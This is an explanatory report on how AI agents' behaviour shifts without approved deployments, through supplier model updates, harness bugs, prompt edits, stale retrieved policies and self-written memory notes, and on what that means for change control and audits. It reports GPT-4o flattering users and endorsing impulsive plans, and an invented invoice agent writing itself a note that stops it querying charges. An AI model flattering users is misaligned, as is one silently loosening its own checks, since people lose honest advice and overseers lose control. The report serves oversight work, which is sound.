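# How AI agents change without a deployment or an approval, and what that means for control review and accountability

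## What does a change process control, and what determines an agent's behaviour?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. Given an invoice, for example, it may look up the matching order, compare the amounts and make the payment. The organisation that runs an agent for its own purposes is its operator, and the outside parties that provide the model, the software around it or a tool are its suppliers. Most operators already have a routine for changing their software, in which somebody asks for a change, somebody else approves it, and a record shows what went into live use and when. This routine suits agents badly because their behaviour depends on a language model, written instructions, stored notes, connected tools and documents, and any of these can change while the approved software stays the same. Lonkar (2026)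 points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that an agent can therefore behave differently with no change to its model.

If an agent has changed since it was tested, the test results apply to an earlier version. This is a practical problem for anyone who has to vouch for the agent, such as a manager who approved it based on those tests or an auditor who may rely on its controls. Controls are measures that keep a risk within limits, such as a cap on payments or a human sign-off.

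### The change process and the assumption beneath it

Much of the vocabulary comes from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud business, gives its definition of a change: adding, modifying or removing "anything that could have a direct or indirect effect on services". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the steps in more detail in its catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* reproduces the current text for firms that sell cloud services to US federal agencies. Suppose a finance team wants its payment software to accept a new invoice format. In an organisation that follows the catalogue, roughly this happens:

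1. The finance team requests the change and gives its reasons.
2. An analyst assesses what the change could break, including security and privacy.
3. Engineers test the new version, for the most sensitive systems in a separate environment.
4. A manager or a committee, often under the name of change advisory board, approves or rejects it.
5. Engineers release the new version into live use and keep the old one in case they need to go back. A recorded release of this sort is a deployment event.
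6. They record what changed and who approved it, and they update the baseline, the documented description of the system as it should be.
7. Later, somebody verifies that the affected controls still work, and from time to time looks for changes that nobody authorised.

Organisations differ over the order of testing and approval, but all of them must first decide which changes to control. NIST asks each organisation to determine and document the types of change it will control, and any other type never enters the process. Boston University's *Engineering IT Change Management* adopts ITIL's broad definition, which covers changes to "anything", but limits the process to production services in the university's service catalogue and their components (servers, applications, databases, networks, documentation and so on), with a list of exclusions. Under a rule like this, an agent that a department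 set up for itself and never entered in the catalogue falls outside the process, as does every later change to it.

Step 7 should catch what the earlier steps miss. NIST's commentary, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, treats unscheduled and unauthorised changes as part of change control. However, none of FedRAMP's sets of mandatory controls includes the periodic search for unauthorised changes. FedRAMP does require many providers to scan for unauthorised hardware, software and firmware, but a reworded instruction or a new stored note is none of these. NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to agents. Its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) lists a volume on them in a series that NIST intends to finish in 2027.

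The whole routine assumes that the system stays the same between recorded releases. Auditors rely on this assumption to avoid repeating some tests. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US listed companies. Under its *AS 2201*, an auditor need not repeat last year's test of a fully automated control if the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective and still being tested, and the auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since it was last tested. Auditors call this benchmarking. *Benchmarking IT application controls*, an article in the Dutch journal *Compact*, explains that the general controls matter so much because they provide the reliable environment in which an automated control runs.

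The PCAOB did not treat an unchanged program as enough to show that a control still works. AS 2201 notes that a program that calculates interest depends on a table of rates. A control designed for only positive amounts stops working when credits begin to appear in the account, even if nobody has changed the control. The auditor must therefore establish the baseline again after a time, and a companion standard, AS 2301, calls for new evidence whenever a control has changed significantly since the auditor tested it. These safeguards are probably enough for an interest calculation, because the program is the main thing that can change and engineers change it by releasing a new version.

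*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) finds the same assumption in how banks manage their statistical models. A bank treats a model as having a "stable identity" between reviews, with the same weights (the numbers that training fixed), inputs and form of output until an explicit change event. The paper argues that agents break this assumption without triggering any of the events the bank watches for, and it proposes replacing the periodic inventory with a continuously updated one. A version of the assumption also appears in services computing, the branch of computer science that studies software offered as a service. *Agentic Services Computing* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the idea that designers fully specify a service's behaviour in advance, whereas an agent carries context and memory that need their own update rules and history.

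### The parts of an agent's configuration

An agent's configuration is everything that shapes its behaviour at a given moment. Lonkar writes it as a tuple, an ordered list with six places:

configuration = (model, instructions, memory, tools, orchestration, governance constraints)

Lonkar needs the list for a statistical gate that an agent's proposed modifications to itself must pass, but it serves just as well for an agent that nobody intends to modify. To see what each place holds, take an invented company whose agent handles incoming invoices. The agent checks each invoice against the order, pays those under $5,000 and passes the rest to a person. (The firms that bill the company are its vendors, to keep them apart from the agent's suppliers.)

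| Part | In the invoice agent | How it bears on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model that an outside company hosts | Produces every answer and every request for a tool from the text it receives |
| Instructions | Two pages on matching invoices with orders and on the $5,000 rule | Enter the model's input on every call |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions, such as "Halden Paper bills freight separately" | Enters the input when a later session begins |
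| Tools | Look up an order, look up a vendor, pay, pass to a person | Their names and descriptions enter the input; the code behind them acts on the company's systems |
| Orchestration | The harness: software that builds the input, runs the tools and manages the history | Determines what the model receives, in what order, and what happens to its requests |
| Governance constraints | The payment system refuses any payment of $5,000 or more from the agent | Block an action after the model has requested it |

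The documents and tables that the agent consults, such as the purchasing policy and the vendor file, also belong in the configuration, because the harness looks them up and puts extracts into the input, a technique known as retrieval. Lonkar's tuple has no separate place for them.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes first-hand how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, assembles the model's input. On each call, the harness sends the model a long text, and the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model therefore has only that text and what training left in its weights to work from.

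The text the model receives comes from several sources. The system message comes first and has the highest priority, and OpenAI's server sets its content. The harness then supplies the tool definitions and the main instructions, using instructions bundled with the software if the user has supplied none. Next it adds a description of the agent's permissions, further instructions gathered from various places, a note on the working environment and finally the user's request. An operator who reads only its own instructions therefore sees only part of the text. When the history exceeds a set limit, Codex also automatically replaces it with a shorter, partly encrypted substitute, a step called compaction.

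Permissions appear here both as text the model reads and as limits that software enforces. Codex gives the model a written description of the folders it may write to, and separately restricts the commands it can run. That restriction covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, have to enforce their own limits. The invoice agent's $5,000 rule likewise exists both as a sentence in its instructions and as a refusal in the payment system. The difference is important for controls because how well the sentence works depends on the model, while the refusal holds whatever the model produces.

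The company approved the agent in March, after a trial on 200 past invoices. The controls are the payment system's limit, a person's decision on every invoice of $5,000 or more, and the match between invoice and order, which the agent performs itself. Once a month an accountant tests the matching by drawing 60 of the agent's payments at random and comparing each with its order and delivery record. In April she finds no errors. That result is evidence about the configuration that ran in April, and it applies to May only if the configuration stayed the same or changed only in ways that do not affect matching. A change of model leaves the payment limit in place but may make the matching less reliable. Even the limit can become less effective while working as designed, for instance if the agent begins to accept a $9,000 order billed as two invoices of $4,500.

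### Three ways a change escapes approval

Changes that never come before the company's change board differ most usefully in who made them.

In a *supplier change*, an outside party releases something new and the operator does not see the change. The company that hosts the invoice agent's model may replace it with a newer one under the same name, or rewrite its system message. Narayanan and Nagaraj observe that a model a bank validated yesterday may run on materially different weights today, with no change event inside the bank. Tools can change even faster. Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation.

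An *unclassed change* is one that the operator's own staff make without regarding it as a change to the agent. For example, someone in accounts might tidy the wording of the agent's instructions, or update the purchasing policy it consults, thinking of it only as editing a document. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of a prompt that staff modify outside change control, after which the agent's purpose may differ from the one listed in the bank's inventory.

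A *self-made change* is one that the agent writes itself. Lonkar lists prompts, memories, tool settings, workflows and control policies among the things that agents now modify in response to their own history. A single note would be enough to change how the invoice agent behaves. After a clerk has twice approved a Halden Paper freight charge that the agent queried, the agent stores "Halden Paper's freight charges need no query", and from then on it pays them without asking.

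Whether these changes had a deployment event depends on whose records are checked. The company that hosts the new model released it, quite possibly after tests and an approval. The finance department may have signed off on the revised purchasing policy, with a date and a signature. Nobody released the agent's note; at most, a log shows when the agent wrote it. So evidence of the first two changes often exists, but whoever holds it had no reason to send it to the people responsible for the agent.

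One of the PCAOB's assurances about purchased software does not hold for hosted models. AS 2201 describes benchmarking as especially suitable for purchased software when program changes are unlikely, for example because the maker gives customers no access to the source code. This is sound for software installed on the company's own machines, because a customer who cannot alter the code keeps the version it bought. Customers have no access to a hosted model's code either, but its maker can alter the model at any time, and the lack of access mainly keeps customers from noticing.

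Some changes fall between categories. The clerk's decisions prompted the freight note, but the agent wrote it and chose to keep it. An employee who installs a self-updating connector makes one unclassed change and allows any number of later changes by the supplier. Sorting both cases by who wrote the latest alteration is workable, because that party's records will show the alteration and an approval step would have to stop that party. This sorting does not yet settle who is to blame.

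### Variation between runs, and a changing world

Not every difference in an agent's behaviour means that the agent has changed. Write *c* for the configuration, *x* for an invoice and *y* for what the agent does with it. A language model normally draws its output at random from a range of likely ones, so *c* and *x* together fix only a probability, p(*y* | *x*, *c*). If q(*x*) is the share of the month's invoices that are of type *x*, the expected share of invoices that the agent handles wrongly is

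error rate = Σₓ q(*x*) × p(wrong action | *x*, *c*)

All three kinds of change alter *c*. Run-to-run variation is a difference in *y* between two runs of an unchanged agent with the same *c* and *x*. A changed world alters *q* but not *c*, as when vendors start sending credit notes that were not in the agent's trial. The error rate can then rise even if the second term of the formula is as good as it was in March.

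The accountant's monthly sample combines the effects of all of these with chance variation in which payments are drawn. If the error rate stays at 1%, a random sample of 60 payments will contain at least one error in about 45% of months. A clean April followed by a single error in May is therefore weak evidence that the agent has changed.

Run-to-run variation also makes it unclear what an approval covers. flashdba's *Decades of Change Management. None of It Was Built for Agentic AI*, an essay on a database blog, describes a change advisory board reviewing an agent that had given different outputs on the same inputs in testing. The paperwork was complete, and nobody asked what the approval would certify. A company can approve a range of behaviours by setting an acceptable error rate and testing against it, as manufacturers do when they sample a production line, so the essay goes too far in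 concluding that corporate governance has no mechanism for this. But somebody has to write the range down. If the March approval of the invoice agent consists of 200 satisfactory results and a signature, no one can say in May whether a given payment lies outside what the board accepted.

The boundary between the agent and the world can also shift. When an invoice arrives with the remark "freight now included in unit price", the remark is part of the world, in a new *x*. Once the agent stores it as a note, it becomes part of *c* and affects how the agent handles every later invoice from that vendor.

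## Which changes do suppliers make that the operator never approves?

A supplier can change anything an agent depends on that the operator does not run itself. This can include the model's weights, the servers that run the model, the harness, the system message, tools on other firms' servers and the model's availability. How much of this applies depends on how the agent reaches its model. Some operators keep their own harness and call the model through an API, an interface that one program uses to send requests to another. Others build on a harness that the supplier maintains, or set up an agent inside a finished product such as ChatGPT, which leaves more of the configuration to the supplier. Most of the public evidence comes from suppliers' own accounts of changes that went wrong, so it leaves out changes that drew no complaints.

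### New weights under an old name

After launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI repeatedly trained the model further and released the new versions under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness within a year, each of which could combine many small training adjustments.

OpenAI had to withdraw a model update that it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. It trains such updates by scoring the model's answers with several signals and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version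 flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had edited the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. People using the same named model therefore encountered three different configurations in less than a week.

The update had gone through a change process. It did well on standard tests and a trial group of users liked it, but no test in the process measured flattery. Some expert testers reported that the behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI gave more weight to the trial users. Because it expected a subtle change, OpenAI did not announce the update proactively, and it later conceded that its release notes had contained too little information. OpenAI had in effect approved the update based on whether ChatGPT's users would like it. An operator whose agent has to contradict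 a vendor would have needed to check whether the agent would still do so.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) measured how far two versions of a model can differ by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

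The fall in accuracy came from a change in how the model responded to the prompt, not from a loss of arithmetic. The June version of GPT-4 answered "not prime" almost every time, which scores about 50% on a set that is half primes and would score close to 100% on a set without any. In March, an instruction to reason step by step raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points. In June it made practically no difference because the model no longer followed it, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. A prompt that an operator had tuned in March would have stopped working by June although nobody had edited it. Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that customers could tell apart, so their results measure how much the versions differed, not how often suppliers swap them unannounced.

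### The same weights on different servers

An operator can also receive worse answers from the same weights, because the supplier chooses the machines and software that run them. Three faults of this kind affected Claude, Anthropic's family of models, between August and early September 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The most widespread fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model went to servers the company had set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a long run of poor answers while others had none. About 30% of the people who used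 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one misrouted message.

The other faults came from releases in the last week of August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. Separately, engineers rewrote the code that selects each next word and removed an old workaround they believed was unnecessary. The workaround had been masking a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and without it the system sometimes excluded the most likely word.

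The share of requests hit by the routing fault depended heavily on where the customer bought the model. It peaked at 0.18% of requests to Sonnet 4 on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic warned that the repair might itself slightly change which words the model considered, and that in rare cases customers might benefit from adjusting a setting again.

Anthropic needed weeks to find the causes. Its evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a traffic change that looked like routine maintenance. Customers learned the details afterwards. In *Anthropic status*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) relayed notices that the company posted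 in September, after it had fixed a Sonnet 4 fault that had lasted almost a month.

### Harness defaults and the system prompt: Claude Code in spring 2026

The best-documented case of harness changes comes from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026 after weeks of complaints that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made, which affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit other firms use to build agents) and another product, Claude Cowork. Customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

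| Change | In force | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model works through a problem before it answers. Anthropic set it to high when it added Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February. Some users then waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium on 4 March. In its own tests, medium had given slightly worse results in much less time on most tasks. A dialog in Claude Code explained the change, and later versions displayed the setting more prominently, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April after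 more complaints. This is the only one of the three changes that Anthropic describes explaining to users when it took effect, and even then the new default applied to everyone who didn't change the setting.

The bug came from an attempt to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history, so the input at each step includes the reasons for previous edits and tool calls. Anthropic's servers also store recently processed input for a while, which makes the next call cheaper. The stored copy expires after a session has been idle for more than an hour, and the servers must then process the whole history again. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to shorten this history by clearing old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, the harness cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent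 a message while the model was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning was lost.

The model kept acting, but its input contained fewer and fewer of the reasons for its earlier actions. Users reported that it repeated itself, forgot things and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast, because the stored copy no longer matched the altered history.

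The length limit was a single addition to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so shortly before its release Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no decline in several weeks of internal testing. It released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, so users who moved to the new model received a new prompt at the same time. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. Removing lines in this way is good evidence of cause, and the drop is less likely to be chance because it appeared in both models. But Anthropic published neither the name of the evaluation nor its margin of error, so it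 is hard to judge how much users lost.

#### Why the checks missed them

Anthropic had seen the drawbacks of lower reasoning effort in its tests but misjudged how much users would mind. Its pre-release evaluations were too narrow to catch the problem with the length limit. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

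Some customers routinely returned to idle sessions, which the supplier treated as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment with the same title as Anthropic's report, Willison (2026) counted 11 idle sessions open on his machine and estimated that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones.

The decline looked random because the problems affected different users at different times, as the dates in the table show. Between 26 March and 7 April, a user who kept the default effort and returned to old sessions had two problems at once, while one who chose high effort and always started new sessions had none until 16 April. No user had any problem from 10 April until a different one began on 16 April. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from the normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations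 nor its staff's use reproduced the problems.

Some users examined their own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had shifted from reading material first towards editing straight away. The symptoms fit Anthropic's three causes, although Anthropic's report does not confirm every claim in the audit. InfoQ also relays a Reddit user's warning that matters more for agents than for chat: a person working alongside the program notices a drop in quality and corrects it, but in an automated workflow the drop may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

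#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact version of Claude Code that customers have. It will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Any change that might trade quality for something else will go through a waiting period, wider tests and a gradual release. Anthropic also opened an account on X to explain its product decisions.

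These steps bring the system prompt into the supplier's change process, which had evidently been lighter for prompts than for code. They do not give customers advance notice of a new prompt or the chance to refuse it. One commenter quoted by InfoQ asked only to be told when the prompt had changed.

### The same bug in the invoice agent

Suppose the invented company built its invoice agent on the Claude Agent SDK, lets the SDK update itself, and was affected by the reasoning bug. On 2 April Halden Paper bills $3,850 for ten boxes at $350 each plus $350 for freight. The agent checks the delivery record and finds that only nine boxes arrived, so it reasons that the company should pay $3,500. It also asks a clerk about the freight charge, which the clerk confirms two hours later.

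The session has now been idle for more than an hour. The delivery record is still in the history, but the reasoning that linked it to a smaller payment is gone, and the newest block of reasoning concerns only freight. The agent may well pay the full $3,850. The payment system would accept this because the amount is below $5,000, and the log will include the clerk's approval of the freight. Nobody at the company requested or approved a change, and the model still has the same name as in March.

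The accountant's monthly sample would probably not help. Say that 5% of payments involve a wait of more than an hour, and that the bug raises the error rate on those from 1% to 11% until Anthropic's fix on 10 April. The error rate for the whole of April is then

1% + 5% × 10% × ⅓ ≈ 1.17%

In months with the bug, a random sample of 60 payments contains at least one error about 51% of the time, compared with about 45% without the bug. The difference is small because the sample is drawn from all of the month's payments, and the bug affects only the few that had to wait.

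### Tool definitions on another firm's server

If the invoice agent looks up vendors through a tool on another firm's Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, that firm writes the tool's name, description and code, and can change the description in one line. The protocol's developer documentation includes an example in which a running server changes a tool's description from "Run the weekly report" to "Run the weekly report and email it". A model that reads the new description may call the tool in different circumstances, but the operator approved the agent with the old one.

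In that example, the server notifies connected clients (the software on the agent's side) each time it registers, rewrites or disables the tool. The notification is the same in all three cases, so the client has to fetch the tool list again and compare it with the previous one to find what changed. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), part of the standard's July 2026 revision, a client receives notifications about changed tools only if it requests them, and a server need not support them.

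Servers must also state how long a client may treat a list of tools as fresh. The Model Context Protocol treats this period as an estimate, and a server may change its tools before it ends. If the server has advertised notifications, it "should" then send one, which in such specifications is a recommendation. The list may also vary with the caller's permissions, according to the Model Context Protocol's page on tools (2026), so a tester who logs in with broader rights than the agent may review a different list from the one the agent uses.

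Some clients do not act on the notification when it arrives. In *MCP*, a post on the forum of Cursor, a maker of programming tools, a user reports that Cursor's command-line program does not fetch the new tool list until the user restarts the session. New tool definitions therefore take effect at a restart, which most organisations regard as harmless.

These rules concern only the list. If the firm that runs the vendor look-up switches to a different database but leaves the description alone, the list stays the same and no notification is due. The previous revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) recommended that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. This helps against a single bad action, but not when an agent pays invoices overnight with nobody present to refuse.

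### Retirement, and the notice that suppliers promise

Suppliers also withdraw models, the one change an operator cannot miss, because requests to the model begin to fail. Make, whose customers link web services into automated workflows, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that every workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they chose another model. A change board can normally reject a change and leave the system as it is, but rejecting this one leaves a broken agent. The board can decide only which replacement to accept and how much testing to do in the time left.

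Notice periods vary a good deal. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a model in its API, at least three months for specialised variants, and possibly only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns call for something faster. Its table of dates does not always match this policy. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, it lists a notice date of 14 October 2026 and a shutdown date of 14 January 2027, three months later, without explanation.

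Anthropic has shortened the notice it promises before retiring a model. In a 2024 version of *Model Deprecations*, it promised at least six months for most models, and it now promises at least 60 days. Sonnet 4.5 received 61, with notice given on 30 September 2026 for a retirement on 30 November. An operator that planned its testing around six months has had to adjust to this change as well. For most current models, Anthropic still lists a date about a year after launch before which it does not expect to retire them.

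Operators who get a model through a reseller or cloud platform may get less notice of its retirement than the maker gives. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own retirement dates for Anthropic's models, and Anthropic advises customers of any cloud platform to check the dates themselves instead of waiting for an email. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* generally provides a first warning 14 days before a model is retired. Notice periods in ChatGPT are also short. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Business customers who had built their own assistants on it had until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

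A supplier can retire an undated model name as well as a dated version. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the name gpt-5-mini would keep working after the dated version behind it shut down, and which model it would then refer to. OpenAI's table now lists both names for shutdown on 11 December 2026. Pinning a version keeps the supplier from substituting another model, but the version lasts only until its retirement date.

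A forced move often changes more than the model. Operators who want less variation between runs have long lowered a setting called temperature to make the choice of each word less random. Claude 4.7 and later models accept only the default value, and a new version of Anthropic's API removes the setting. The company that approved its invoice agent at a low temperature would have to approve the successor without one. OpenAI is also retiring Agent Builder, a tool for building agents, and the feature that stored customers' prompts on its servers, both on 30 November 2026. Its evaluation service, which a customer might have used to test the replacement, is already read-only and shuts down the same day.

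The promises are firmest for retirement, which operators would notice in any case, and much looser for changes that leave the agent running.

| Supplier change | What the supplier promises |
|---|---|
| Retirement of a model in an API | OpenAI: at least six months, less for specialised and preview models; Anthropic: at least 60 days |
| Update to a model in ChatGPT | OpenAI: an announcement, even for subtle updates, with known limitations; no period in advance |
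| New default or system prompt in Claude Code | Anthropic: wider testing and gradual release; no period in advance |
| Change to the servers that run Claude | Anthropic: continuous quality checks on live systems; no notice to customers |
| Changed tool list on an MCP server | Model Context Protocol: a notification, if the client asked for it and the server supports it |

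## Which changes do the operator's own staff and data bring in outside the change process?

The operator's own staff can change much of an agent's configuration. They write its instructions and the documents it looks up, grant its permissions and connect its tools, usually while doing some other job.

### Everyday edits to the invoice agent

| What staff do | What it does to the invoice agent | What record remains |
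|---|---|---|
| A clerk adds "Treat carriage as freight" to the instructions | It stops querying carriage charges, including some that no order mentions | The new text on a settings page, perhaps with a date |
| Finance uploads a revised purchasing policy | It may apply the new rule, the old one, or each in turn | An upload date in a shared folder |
| IT lets the agent's account edit the vendor file, so that it can correct addresses | It can now also change the bank account that a payment goes to | An access ticket that names an account and a right |
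| A buyer connects it to a shared mailbox, so that it can find missing delivery notes | New tool descriptions enter its input, and so does text from anyone who emails that address | A consent entry in the mail system |
| An administrator switches on a scanning feature in the accounting software | It receives totals that the feature has read, with any misreadings | A line in the supplier's administration log |

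None of these edits needs a deployment, because the harness or the connected systems pick up the new text, permission or setting the next time the agent runs. Most of the edits leave a trace, but the traces sit in five systems with five owners, and probably none refers to the invoice agent. Anyone trying to find out how the agent was configured when it paid a particular invoice in May would have to know to check all five logs.

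The wider permission is probably the most dangerous. The $5,000 limit still works, but it doesn't control whose bank account receives $4,900. The Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026), a summary of conference sessions for company lawyers, warns that a poorly configured agent can exceed its intended authority without any conventional security breach, and that a supplier may enable features, or widen its access to customer information, in ways that nobody considered in the original review. The agent receives the same misread totals whether the supplier turns on the scanning feature for every customer, which is a supplier change, or the company's administrator ticks the box, which is an unclassed one.

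### Two versions of one policy

Suppose the agent's instructions require it to send a person every invoice of $5,000 or more, and any smaller one that the purchasing policy reserves for a person. The policy's threshold is also $5,000 until 1 June, when finance lowers it to $2,500. The finance director signs the new policy and a clerk uploads it to the folder the agent searches. The clerk leaves the old version there because the auditors may want to see which rules applied earlier in the year. Nobody changes the instructions, the code or the payment system.

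On 3 June an invoice for $3,850 arrives, and retrieval works roughly like this:

1. The software has already cut every document in the folder into passages and turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The harness turns the agent's question, such as "Who must approve an invoice for $3,850?", into a vector **q** in the same way.
3. It scores each passage's vector **d** by cosine similarity, (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|), which is higher the closer the two vectors are in direction.
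4. It places the best-scoring passage in the model's input.

The two passages on approval differ only in a dollar figure, so their scores are almost the same. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same problem with a policy amended from 30 days to 60, where the software cannot tell the versions apart without some signal about time. A slight difference in how the agent words its question can then decide which passage comes first. The two versions have the same rule for invoices under $2,500 and for those of $5,000 or more. For invoices in between, the agent pays if it gets the old passage and asks a person if it gets the new one.

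The company's existing checks would miss this. Suppose 80% of invoices are under $5,000, 20% of all invoices fall between $2,500 and $5,000, and the old passage comes first in half of cases. The agent then pays 70% of all invoices, and one in seven of its payments lacks an approval that the new policy requires. Eight or nine of the 60 payments in the accountant's June sample would lack that approval. All of them could pass because each matches its order and delivery record, and the payment system's limit does not stop them.

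*VersionRAG* (2025) gives a real example of this confusion from the documentation of Node.js, a programming platform. For a question that named version 15.14.0, ordinary retrieval returned similar passages from three versions. One marked the function as deprecated, while earlier ones listed it as experimental or stable. The paper proposes storing how a document's versions relate to one another and using those relationships in the search. This raised accuracy on the paper's test set from 58% to 90%, according to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings*. The invoice agent's task is harder in one respect, because its question does not name a version.

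Placing both passages in the input would leave the choice to the model, and models choose badly here. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. They tested each model with one outdated document on the questions it had answered correctly on its own. A Llama model switched to a wrong answer in 30% of these cases and a Qwen model in 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the documentation over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. An operator has good reason to give that instruction, since company policy should outrank what the model learned in training.

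In 50 of the cases, the researchers kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the document was valid in one run and out of date in the other. The models adjusted only slightly. When the prompt included the old rule's end date, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

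These experiments used public facts that the models already knew. The invoice agent's model never learned the company's purchasing policy, so it has no correct answer to compare with the old passage, and the results may understate the risk. They do suggest a simple fix, writing "Not valid after 31 May" into the old policy. The line has to appear next to the rule, because a notice on the first page may end up in a different passage when the software splits the document. Ranking newer documents higher is less reliable. It reduced wrong answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but Ahmed and colleagues found that incorrect dates can favour the outdated text. A clerk who corrects a typing error in the old file might give it a misleadingly recent date.

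### The Grok incidents of 2025

In the policy case, Finance approved the new rule and nothing required anyone to tell the agent's owner, so nobody bypassed a review. The clearest public examples of skipped reviews come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI both makes the chatbot Grok and runs it on the social network X, so its staff's edits to Grok's instructions are changes by the operator.

In February 2025, X users noticed a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed this and said an employee had made the change believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. In a post quoted in VentureBeat's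 *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, a former xAI engineer asked whether people could change the prompt without review. In his quoted posts, Babuschkin mentions no formal review that the employee bypassed, only a conversation that should have taken place.

xAI did have a code review process for prompt changes before the May incident. On 14 May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a picture of a dog. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its review process "was circumvented". The company promised further checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. According to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries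 to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, it also promised to publish Grok's prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

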